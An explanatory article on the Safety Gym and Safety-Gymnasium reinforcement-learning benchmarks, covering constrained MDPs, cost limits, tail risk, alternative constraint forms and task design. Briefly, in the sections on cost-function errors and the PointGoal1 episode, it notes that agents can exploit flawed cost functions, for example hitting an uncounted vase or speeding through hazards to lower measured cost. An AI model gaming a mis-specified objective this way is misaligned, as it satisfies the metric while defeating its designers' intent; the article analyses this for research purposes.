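# Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium: benchmarks for reinforcement learning under safety constraints

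## Reinforcement learning with a cost limit

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are collections of simulated robot tasks for testing learning algorithms. In each task, a robot has a job to do, such as driving to a series of targets, while avoiding certain objects and areas. The simulator scores the job and counts unsafe events separately, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the job while keeping the count under a limit. OpenAI published Safety Gym in 2019. A group at Peking University published Safety-Gymnasium, a rebuilt and larger version, in 2023.

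### Learning by trial and error

The benchmarks test algorithms for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (for these robots, mostly sensor readings), picks an action (how hard to drive, how far to turn) and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. An episode is the run of steps from one reset to the next, and the return is the sum of the rewards in one episode.

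An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network that, during training, outputs a probability distribution over actions, so the same observation can lead to different actions. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates which actions led to more return than usual, adjusts the network to make those actions more likely, and repeats the process with the adjusted policy. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained their simpler robots for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

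A reinforcement learning agent finds out that an action is bad by taking it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone standing nearby. A fence, or a switch that cuts the power when a person comes close, solves this for a single arm, but there is no such easy remedy for a system that works in many different places. Safe exploration is the general problem of avoiding unacceptable events while the agent is still learning, as well as afterwards.

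Most training takes place in simulators, where a collision hurts nobody. Ray and colleagues argue that the problem still matters because they expect that good simulators will be hard to build for very complex systems and for situations in which AI systems deal with people, and that training will therefore move into the real world. The two suites are themselves simulators, and their unsafe events are harmless stand-ins that researchers can count easily and under the same conditions for every algorithm.

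### Adding a cost and a limit

In both suites, the environment returns a reward and a separate cost at every step. The cost marks unsafe events. By default, Safety Gym sets it to 1 on a step where something unsafe happens and to 0 otherwise, so the cost of an episode is the number of unsafe steps in it.

A cost limit, written $d$, is the largest average episode cost that a policy may have. Safety Gym defines the costs, but the experimenter chooses the limit. Ray and colleagues chose 25, and later work has often used the same value. In an episode of 1,000 steps, this allows unsafe events on 2.5% of steps, which would be unacceptable for a real vehicle. The value is used to compare algorithms and isn't based on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

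Reward, cost and limit together make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a table of probabilities for the next state, and those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, as in the 2019 experiments, the problem reads:

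$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. Episodes differ because the policy picks actions partly at random and because the simulator rearranges the objects each time. In words: among the policies whose average episode cost is at most $d$, find the one with the highest average return. (Theoretical papers often discount later steps, so that they weigh less in both sums. The experiments report plain sums.)

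Suppose a robot has only three policies to choose from. It can drive straight to each target, detour around most hazards, or move only where the floor is clear.

| Policy | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 30 | 60 |
| Detour | 20 | 20 |
| Clear floor only | 8 | 0 |

Without a limit, Straight is optimal because the return doesn't reflect its 60 unsafe steps. With a limit of 25, Straight is ruled out and Detour is optimal. With a limit of 10, only the clear-floor policy is allowed. At a limit of 25, the clear-floor policy has no advantage for avoiding every unsafe step, because a CMDP doesn't penalize cost below the limit. The optimal policy therefore accepts more cost, up to the limit, whenever that increases the return.

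If the robot may mix policies, it can earn a higher return within the limit. Suppose it tosses a weighted coin before each episode, driving Straight one time in eight and taking the Detour otherwise. The average cost is 60/8 + 20 × 7/8 = 25, exactly at the limit, and the average return rises from 20 to 21.25, which is higher than that of any single policy the limit allows. An ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy with one fixed action in each state, but under constraints the best policy may have to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that discounted problems need little randomising: with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises.

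A drawback of the mixture is that one episode in eight now has an expected cost of 60, more than twice the limit, even though the mixture still satisfies the constraint.

### On average, in every episode, throughout training

People who ask for a "safe" learning agent may want low cost on average, in every episode, or throughout training. The CMDP as written above limits only the average cost.

A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average is 10, within a limit of 25, though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. They also measured real policies. One of their tests used PointGoal1, a task in which the simplest robot drives to targets among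 hazards, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep each successive policy within the limit. Over three training runs, with 100 test episodes each, CPO's average cost was 19, but the ten worst episodes of a run averaged 139. The worst tenth of the episodes therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the total cost, and the rest average less than 6. With only three runs, the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between 19 and 139 is wide enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

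Because cost cannot be negative, a limit on average cost also limits how often single episodes can have a very high cost. If the average is at most 25, then at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. This is a weak guarantee, and a stronger one requires a different constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms. The one that matches "low cost in every episode" requires an episode's total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. Stricter forms set a limit at every step, which suits applications such as medical treatment and planetary exploration, where even one bad step may be unacceptable. Other forms cap the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state.

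The last of these is linked to the average, because the chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A small enough limit on the average therefore also limits the chance. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to define a cost function. For an episode of $T+1$ steps and a tolerated probability $\delta$, each unsafe step has a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$, each safe step has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this allows at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per episode on average. Holding the chance of any unsafe event to 5% this way means setting the limit at 0.05, which is 500 times tighter than the customary 25. However, a policy can meet the limit on the chance and still exceed the limit on the average. For example, a policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in one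 episode out of 100, and none in the others, has only a 1% chance of an unsafe event, but its average cost is 1, which is 20 times the limit of 0.05.

The demand about training concerns which policies the limit applies to. An algorithm may run thousands of episodes that exceed the limit before it finds a policy that respects it. In a simulator only the final policy need matter, but with the flailing robot arm the earlier episodes matter too. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy the agent runs during learning to have an expected cost of at most $d$. A single episode may still exceed $d$, because the limit is on the average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats problems with a stricter requirement, in which the constraint must hold with probability 1 even during training.

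An agent that does not know in advance which actions are unsafe cannot find out without trying at least one of them. As *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out, this makes it impossible to explore an unknown CMDP without any violation unless one assumes something more. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) mentions two typical assumptions: that the system's behaviour is regular enough to predict, or that the agent starts with a safe policy. An agent that enters Safety Gym with an untrained network has no safe policy, so it is reasonable to ask only that its violations be few and small, and that they eventually stop.

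To measure this over the whole of training, Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 per episode, a run that keeps to the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. The measure's weakness is that episodes below the limit offset those above it. A learner that swings between policies with costs of 50 and 0, spending half its time on each, has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) therefore adds up only the excess over the limit, without subtracting anything for episodes below it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that swings can cancel out, but they keep the cost rate because every unit of cost is an unsafe event, whether or not the limit is exceeded, and because runs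 of different lengths remain roughly comparable.

Safety Gym's own protocol thus covers two of the demands by reporting the average episode cost, which can be compared with the limit, and the cost rate over training. Neither figure depends on how the cost is spread across episodes, so an agent can score well on both and still have the kind of uneven costs that Tetteh and Fleming found.

### From queues to robots

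The mathematics is much older than the benchmarks. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified theory of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, who minimises one cost while keeping the others under fixed bounds. In the 2010s researchers combined such constraints with neural networks, but they tested their algorithms on tasks they had built themselves and scored them in different ways. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds of 2017, a set of small grid puzzles, included just one meant for safe exploration. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019 to provide a common test. About two years later an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* that there was "no active development of Safety Gym" because there was not enough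 need for it, though many researchers had used it. A copy of the repository's front page on the software index Ecosyste.ms gives its status as "Archive" and says to expect no updates, and SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai* still listed it that way some six years after its creation. Safety Gym also depends on mujoco-py, which connects Python to the physics simulator MuJoCo and lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, give that as one reason for rebuilding the suite. Their group at Peking University opened its repository in January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, and presented the work the same year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

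## The argument for stating safety as a constraint

In 2019 researchers had no agreed definition of safe exploration. Some counted an agent as safe if it never entered a state that people had labelled unsafe, others if it could undo its mistakes, and others if its return never fell during training. Ray and colleagues proposed that the field standardise on constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises return subject to limits on cost. Their proposal was about how to state the problem, not which algorithm to use. They took the idea from safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm.

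### A fine or a limit

The usual alternative is to put safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever something unsafe happens. OpenAI's announcement explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and keeps it fixed. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

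One premise of the argument is that a task and its safety rules are separate instructions, which a single reward combines. Suppose a robot loses 0.4 points of reward for each unsafe step. A final score of 12 could mean a return of 20 with 20 unsafe steps, or a return of 12 with none. Recording task reward and unsafe steps separately shows which happened. This is a good reason to keep separate totals, but it doesn't show that unsafe steps need a limit. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which looks for good trade-offs among several quantities, also keeps such totals separate, and Ray and colleagues accept that this part of their argument supports it equally.

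A second premise, more specific to constraints, is that a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

The robot with three policies from the previous section shows why it is difficult to choose a penalty. With a penalty of $w$ per unsafe step, Straight scores $30 - 60w$, Detour scores $20 - 20w$ and the clear-floor policy scores 8. Detour scores best only when $w$ is between 0.25 and 0.6. We can calculate this range because we already know every policy's return and cost, which a designer doesn't know before training. If the reward for each target doubles, the range becomes 0.5 to 1.2, and a penalty of 0.4 makes Straight the best choice instead of Detour. A limit of 25 unsafe steps allows the same policies before and after the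 change.

A fixed penalty also fails to single out the best policy that the limit allows, the mixture of Straight and Detour with an average cost of exactly 25. At a penalty of 0.25, Straight, Detour and all mixtures of the two score 15, even the mixtures that exceed the limit. At any other penalty, some single policy scores higher than the best allowed mixture.

The premise holds, but the designer still has to choose the limit. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) ran existing algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium with limits of 0 and 15. On the easier tasks, the looser limit made the policies much less safe and barely raised their rewards. On the harder tasks, it raised rewards modestly but made the policies clearly less safe. They conclude that researchers who use positive limits are treating a statement of what is safe as a setting to tune. A limit is easier to interpret than a penalty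 because it is a number of unsafe steps per episode, but the designer still can't tell in advance how much a given limit will reduce the return.

### Safety while the agent is learning

It is true, as the third premise states, that even a well-chosen penalty guarantees nothing about the policies an agent runs before it finds the best one. But setting a limit doesn't make training safe either. Ray and colleagues note that a CMDP specifies which policies are acceptable, but not how an agent can explore using only those policies.

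In their car example, the algorithm raises the fine when the car is having too many collisions, so the collisions come first. A learned Lagrange multiplier, the weight that many of these algorithms put on cost, works the same way. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm raises the multiplier in proportion to how far the average cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and rises by 0.001 for each unit of excess, and the robot starts out driving Straight, with an average cost of 60 against a limit of 25. Each batch then adds 0.035 to the multiplier, so the robot drives eight batches at more than twice the limit before the multiplier passes 0.25 and Detour becomes the better choice.

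Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), draws the same distinction. With a learned penalty coefficient, only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. CPO, which Achiam had earlier helped to develop, computes a new coefficient at every update to avoid this limitation. The third premise is therefore an argument for algorithms of this kind, and the constraint is only the standard by which researchers can judge them. Some later researchers have dropped the aim of safety during training. Wagner and colleagues, for example, assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, and ask only whether the final policy is safe.

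### Whether safety has a saturation point

Ray and colleagues' fourth premise is that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. They therefore prefer constraints to multi-objective methods, because a constraint's limit marks that point and multi-objective methods have no standard equivalent.

This is plausible for some costs. A delivery robot that must get home before its battery runs out gains little from arriving with twice the reserve it needs. It is much less plausible for collisions, since five collisions are better than 20 even if the limit is 25.

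The evaluation rules in the same paper also fit badly with the premise. When two agents satisfy the limit and earn the same return, Ray and colleagues rank the one with the lower cost rate first. The cost rate covers all of training, so a lower figure may reflect fewer early violations, but they chose it because they hold that every unit of cost matters, even below the limit. If that is right, a fall from 20 to 5 is a gain in safety, and the saturation point is zero. The premise seems to hold for things that people accept in moderate amounts, such as wear and fuel use, but Safety Gym's costs stand for dangerous areas and collisions.

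### Errors in the cost function

Constrained reinforcement learning requires designers to specify costs as well as rewards, and they can make mistakes in both. Ray and colleagues discuss this as a central concern about their proposal. The concern comes from research on alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. A reward or cost function can look correct and still lead to behaviour that nobody wanted, so critics argue that constraints only move the problem from one function to the other. Much alignment research tries to avoid hand-written specifications, for instance by learning a reward function from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

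In Level 1 of the Safety Gym task where a robot drives to a series of targets, for example, the scene includes one vase, which represents a fragile object, but the cost function ignores it. An agent could hit the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. The omission is deliberate, but an accidental one would have the same effect.

Ray and colleagues reply that the two lines of research are compatible, because the methods that learn rewards from human data can learn costs too. This answers the complaint that constraints depend on hand-written rules, but the deeper objection remains because a learned cost function can also be wrong.

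They also conjecture that constraints may make safety rules easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and may make agents follow them more reliably. A reward function for assembling widgets may help little with assembling doodads, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. Their support for the conjecture is indirect. Learning algorithms tend to need less data when they build in correct assumptions about a problem, and Ray and colleagues think the division into dos and don'ts is such an assumption.

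The 2019 experiments did not test the conjecture, so the evidence had to come from later work. OpenAI's announcement listed safe transfer and costs based on human preferences among its open problems, and Achiam's thesis repeated the conjecture two years later in almost the same words. The example also favours the conjecture, because hardly any task requires a robot to strike someone. Other prohibitions depend on the task, since a surgical robot, for example, has to cut people. In Safety Gym's Button task, the robot must press the highlighted button and incurs a cost for pressing any other, so pressing the same button can be the goal at one moment and a violation the next.

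### Being able to go back

Safety can also be defined without listing harms. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an agent safe if it can probably return to where it started. They compare this to a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough that the helicopter will land safely if it is shut down. Most exploration methods of the time assumed ergodicity, which means that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other, and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter because it can't recover on its own after a crash.

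In their definition, an agent follows an exploration policy until a recall time $T$, which may come at any moment, and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level $p$ if some return policy brings the agent back to its home state with probability at least $p$. This probability accounts for both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The agent must use the same return policy however the world works. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right and the agent can't tell which, setting out is unsafe, even though a way back certainly exists.

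Ray and colleagues consider reversibility flawed as a general definition of safety. They say it is a good rule of thumb in some robotics problems, but it rules out good irreversible actions, such as gluing two parts of a widget together, along with bad ones. If the description of the state leaves out the parts and counts only the robot's own position, then a robot that knocks someone over and drives back to where it started has done nothing irreversible. The definition also doesn't cover many of Safety Gym's own violations. Its hazards are circles on the floor with no physical effect, and a robot can drive into one and out again.

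Moldovan and Abbeel anticipate part of this. They reject certain return as too strict, because almost any physical system has some small chance of an unlucky sequence that breaks it, and they let the user choose $p$. They also argue against defining safety by a list of safe states and actions. In one of their examples, a safe policy and a policy that is certain to reach a dead end pass through the same state and share an action, so neither the state nor the action can be classified as safe or unsafe on its own. Safety depends on the whole policy, including how often it visits a state. A limit on total cost accounts for this, since it applies to policies and adds up the cost of repeated visits.

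Despite the dispute, the two definitions are mathematically close. Deciding whether any policy meets the return requirement is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore substitute a stricter condition that they can compute. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for returning, then looks for the highest-reward exploration policy whose estimated chance of return is at least $p$. This second step is itself a constrained Markov decision process, so the disagreement is about what to constrain.

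One advantage of reversibility here is that the designer specifies a home state and doesn't have to foresee each harm. But the agent must predict the effects of its actions well enough to recognise danger before reaching it, which an untrained network in Safety Gym can't do. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines reversibility with an explicit safety constraint. The agent starts from states known to be safe, takes only actions that it can show to satisfy the constraint, and keeps the ability to return.

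### Harms that must never happen

Average cost is the right measure for a fatal accident when a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. Each episode's total cost is then either 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of a crash, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* notes. A limit of 0.001 allows one crash in a thousand episodes. The average becomes misleading only when an episode can contain many unsafe events.

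Wagner and colleagues accept a positive limit for resource use and wear, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so its limit should be zero. A CMDP can already express this. Cost is never negative, so an expected cost of zero means unsafe events have probability zero.

However, the standard algorithms cope badly with a limit of zero. The average cost can never fall below zero, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it starts too high, the agent stays overcautious. Wagner and colleagues trained ten existing algorithms and their own with this limit, in five runs of 20 million steps each. On the two Level 2 tasks in which a robot drives to targets, no algorithm completed more than 89% of its episodes without a violation, and every algorithm above 80% had an average return of zero or less. Their own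 algorithm earned a positive return on both tasks, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. They recommend adding other safeguards when deploying a trained agent.

These results concern particular algorithms and don't show that zero is impossible to reach. But if Moldovan and Abbeel are right that physical systems always have some chance of failure, a designer has to name an acceptable probability anyway.

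### Stricter forms of limit

Ray and colleagues mention three alternatives to a limit on expected total cost, but don't use them in their experiments. The first limits the probability of a bad episode. The second limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. The third sets a separate limit in every state.

The table applies some of these to the uneven policy from the previous section, which has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest. $C$ is the cost of an episode, and the numerical limits are examples.

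| What the limit applies to | Condition | Value for the uneven policy | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episode | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | 10 | Yes |
| Probability of a bad episode | $\Pr(C \ge 50) \le 0.05$ | 0.10 | No |
| Worst tenth of episodes | $\mathrm{CVaR} \le 25$ | 100 | No |
| Every episode | $\Pr(C \le 25) = 1$ | 0.90 | No |

A cap on probability does not limit how high the cost can go in the bad episodes. If 4% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 each, the policy still satisfies the second condition. CVaR accounts for this, but it depends on rare events, so estimating it takes many episodes. A test of 100 episodes contains only ten from the worst tenth. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that methods based on probabilities or CVaR are only as good as their probability estimates. The condition on every episode is the strictest in the table. *Saute RL* (2022), which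 develops an algorithm for it, describes it as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR.

Another option is to transform the cost before averaging it. *SteinGate* (2026) limits the expected value of a smooth function of cost, so that rare catastrophes don't average out. If the function were the square, for example, the uneven policy would average 1,000 and a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode would average 100, though both have the same average cost.

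The expected total remains popular largely because it is convenient. As Wachi and colleagues explain, it has the same structure as the expected return, so an algorithm can train on one signal that combines reward and cost at each step. The probability of a bad episode doesn't split into steps this way, because how much one violation matters depends on how many others the episode contains. Most researchers who want to limit the chance of entering an unsafe state therefore rely on extra assumptions or approximations, such as the limit on expected unsafe steps described earlier.

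A limit in every state prevents another kind of averaging, in which safe behaviour in one state offsets danger in another. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit for each step from the total budget. While the robot is running, the method calculates how much of the budget remains and how long it must last, sets a threshold for the next action, and replaces any action that would exceed it. This requires a usable estimate of an action's cost before the robot takes it. One machine may also need several kinds of limit at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drones, which need a collision limit that applies in every state, a statistical limit on network delay over a period of time, and a limit on battery reserve for the whole mission.

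In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) object to the usual constraint on expected total cost for another reason. The expectation is taken only from the start of the episode. A robot may therefore satisfy the constraint and still reach a crowded passage from which its expected future cost is far too high, because episodes that never lead there keep the average low. Gan and Mandal instead require that, after every possible sequence of events, the expected future cost stay within a limit that depends on the current state.

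Under this stricter requirement, an agent may need a policy with memory. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, then enters the same corridor, where a risky shortcut brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 if it started in the first room and 1 if it started in the second. A policy without memory must always refuse the shortcut, because it acts the same way whichever room the robot came from. A policy with memory can take the shortcut in the half of episodes that begin in the second room. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but their algorithm efficiently finds a nearly optimal policy with memory if small violations are tolerable. Their proofs concern problems with a finite number of states and known probabilities, and a robot in Safety Gym has neither.

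## How a Safety Gym task works

A Safety Gym task combines a robot, a job and a set of things to avoid. OpenAI defined 27 combinations as a fixed benchmark and also released the program that builds them, so researchers can make their own. Each task is a list of settings that specify which robot to load, how many objects of each kind to place, and which kinds have a cost. The MuJoCo physics simulator then computes how everything moves and collides.

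### The robots

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, Car and Doggo. Point slides over a flat plane. One actuator turns it and another drives it forwards or backwards, so the policy can control direction and speed separately. A small block on its front helps it push boxes. Car has two driven wheels side by side and a free-rolling wheel at the back. It goes straight when the driven wheels spin at the same speed and turns when they don't, so the policy has to coordinate them for every manoeuvre.

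Doggo has four legs and 12 controls, two at each hip and one at each knee, so its policy must learn to walk as well as to navigate. Ray and colleagues designed it so that random actions should keep it upright and move it some distance, which helps early in training, when the policy acts more or less at random. The same task is available for all three robots, so researchers can compare results across robots to see how much of an algorithm's difficulty comes from controlling the body.

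An action consists of one number between −1 and 1 for each actuator. The main source file, *engine.py*, advances the physics ten times per action by default. Ray and colleagues partly tuned the scaling of actions by hand and warn that it may not be the best choice. The scaling matters most for algorithms that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, because it determines which action is closest.

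### The jobs and their rewards

In the Goal task, the robot drives to a circular area on the floor. In Button, it must touch whichever of several fixed buttons is highlighted. In Push, it pushes a box into a goal area. Each time the robot succeeds, the simulator picks a new goal position or button and leaves everything else where it is, so the robot can succeed many times in one episode.

The reward has two parts. The sparse part is 1 each time the robot succeeds. With this part alone, an untrained robot would get no reward until it reached a goal by chance. The benchmark tasks therefore add a shaped part, which rewards progress at every step. For Goal and Button, the reward at step $t$ is

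$$r_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t) + g_t$$

where $D_t$ is the distance in metres from the robot to the current goal, and $g_t$ is 1 if the robot reaches the goal at that step and 0 otherwise. Moving away from the goal gives a negative reward. In Push, the shaped part has two terms, one for bringing the robot closer to the box and one for bringing the box closer to the goal. Because Car has trouble with the standard box, Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives it a smaller one with half the density.

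The shaped rewards add up to the total reduction in distance, whatever route the robot takes. Suppose the goal area has a radius of 0.3 m and the robot starts 1.5 m from its centre. The robot earns 1.2 for closing the distance and 1 for arriving, even if it takes a detour. Driving back and forth earns it nothing extra. The only disadvantage of a detour is that it takes more steps, which leaves fewer for reaching later goals.

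### Five things to avoid

Safety Gym has five kinds of unsafe element. The table shows when each one produces a cost by default and which benchmark tasks include it.

| Element | Physical behaviour | Unsafe event | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | The robot's centre is inside the circle | All three |
| Vase | Light block that slides when the robot hits it | The robot touches the vase, or the vase is moving | Goal |
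| Pillar | Rigid column that blocks the robot | The robot touches it | Push |
| Wrong button | Small fixed sphere | The robot touches it while another button is highlighted | Button |
| Gremlin | Small box that moves in a circle | The robot touches it | Button |

These elements require different skills. A hazard doesn't obstruct the robot, so the shortest route often runs through it, and only the cost gives the agent a reason to go around. A pillar blocks the way, so even an agent that maximizes only reward must learn to avoid it. A vase can keep sliding after a collision, and each step on which it moves is unsafe, even if the robot has already left. The robot has to anticipate a gremlin's path and stay out of it.

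In the Button task, the highlight moves after the robot presses the correct button. For the next ten steps, touching a wrong button incurs no cost and the sensor for buttons reads zero, according to the cost and sensor code in a modified copy of Safety Gym that zifanwu (2024) published in *CAL*. Without this delay, a robot still touching the button it had just pressed could incur a cost as soon as the highlight moved.

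### What the agent observes

Every robot has an accelerometer, a velocimeter, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, which measure its motion and orientation. Robots with joints also have sensors for joint angles and speeds. The simulator gives each angle as a sine and a cosine, because an angle in degrees would jump from 359 to 0 when a joint completed a full turn.

To locate objects, the robots use pseudo-lidar. Real lidar finds distances with laser light, and Safety Gym can imitate it by tracing rays through the scene. By default, however, the simulator computes the readings directly from the positions of the objects. In the benchmark tasks it divides the circle around the robot into 16 equal sectors. For each sector it finds the nearest object of one kind and returns

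$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{3}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance in metres from the robot to the object's centre. An object 1.5 m away gives 0.5, and anything more than 3 m away gives 0. If the simulator did nothing else, the readings would jump whenever an object crossed from one sector into the next. It therefore adds a weaker signal to the neighbouring sectors, which also helps the agent tell where in a sector the object lies.

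The agent has a separate lidar for each kind of object. The hazard lidar detects only hazards, so a vase in front of a hazard doesn't hide it. In the Button task, one lidar detects all the buttons and another detects only the highlighted one. The agent doesn't have to identify objects, but it still has to learn which kinds are dangerous. This makes it easier to study how an agent learns to avoid danger, but it leaves out errors of perception, such as mistaking a person for a shadow. Safety Gym has an optional camera, but OpenAI supported it only minimally and did not test it extensively, according to the project's README on Ecosyste.ms.

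The observations leave out some useful information. The lidar shows where a gremlin is but not which way it is moving, and the networks that Ray and colleagues trained can't infer this because they have no memory of earlier observations. By default, the agent also can't observe how much of the episode is left, and *engine.py* has no setting for adding the cost so far to the observations. A policy without memory therefore can't become more careful after using up most of its cost limit. It can still keep the average cost low, but it is hard for it to keep every episode within the limit without being too cautious in most of them.

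### Names, levels and the smaller test set

An environment's full name consists of a prefix, robot, task, level and version, as in *Safexp-PointGoal1-v0*. Researchers usually shorten this to PointGoal1. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments. The nine at Level 0 have no unsafe elements, and researchers use them to check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The 18 at Levels 1 and 2 are the benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning.

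| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8 hazards, and 1 vase without a cost | 10 hazards and 10 vases |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | 2 hazards, and 1 pillar without a cost | More hazards, and pillars with a cost |

The numbers for Goal come from the Safety-Gymnasium documentation page *Goal*, which credits the task to Safety Gym, and those for Push come from the documentation's page on that task. According to the same documentation, the simulator places objects for Goal in a square that is 2 m on a side at Level 0, 3 m at Level 1 and 4 m at Level 2. Because the square grows, Level 2 has fewer hazards per square metre than Level 1 (0.63 compared with 0.89). With the vases included, the density of costly objects rises from 0.89 to 1.25 per square metre, so the vases probably account for most of the added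 difficulty.

Training on all 18 environments is expensive. Ray and colleagues train Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, so one run in every environment takes 720 million steps. For researchers with less computing power, they recommend a subset called SG6:

- PointGoal1
- PointGoal2
- PointButton1
- PointPush1
- CarGoal1
- DoggoGoal1

One run of SG6 takes 150 million steps, about a fifth as many as the full set. The subset includes every robot, every task and both constrained levels, but not in equal numbers. Four of its six environments use Point, four use the Goal task, and only PointGoal2 is at Level 2. An average over SG6 can therefore hide poor results on Car, Doggo and the harder levels of Button and Push.

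### One episode of PointGoal1

At the start of the episode, the simulator places the robot, the goal, eight hazards and one vase at random points in the 3 m square, with the robot facing a random direction. Each object has a keepout radius, and no two objects may be closer than the sum of their radii. If the simulator fails 100 times to find room for an object, it discards the layout and starts again. The keepout radii ensure that the robot starts outside every hazard, and the program stops with an error if the starting cost is not zero.

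Suppose the goal's centre is 1.5 m straight ahead of the agent, and a hazard is centred halfway to it. The goal's radius is 0.3 m and the hazard's is 0.2 m. The agent receives 48 lidar readings, 16 each for the goal, hazards and vases, plus readings from its motion sensors. In the direction of travel, the goal lidar reads 0.5 and the hazard lidar reads 0.75. The policy outputs two numbers, one for turning and one for driving.

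If the robot drives straight ahead at 2 cm per step, it earns a reward of 0.02 on each step. After about 28 steps its centre enters the hazard. The hazard doesn't slow the robot, which keeps earning reward, but each step now also incurs a cost of 1. The hazard is 0.4 m across, so the crossing takes 20 steps and incurs a total cost of 20, out of a limit of 25 for the whole episode. The robot reaches the goal area at step 60 with a return of 2.2.

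A robot that steered perfectly around the edge of the hazard would travel only about 5 cm further and arrive three steps later, with the same return and no cost. Several hazards close together would require longer detours, and a real policy doesn't steer perfectly. But the eight hazards cover only about 11% of the square, so there is usually room to go around them. In this task, an agent that gives up much of its return to stay safe probably hasn't learned to navigate well.

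The cost measures how long the robot is inside a hazard, so crossing at 4 cm per step would halve it to 10. This encourages the agent to speed up inside a hazard, which would be the wrong response to many real dangers. Only the position of the robot's centre counts, so part of its body can extend over the edge without adding to the cost.

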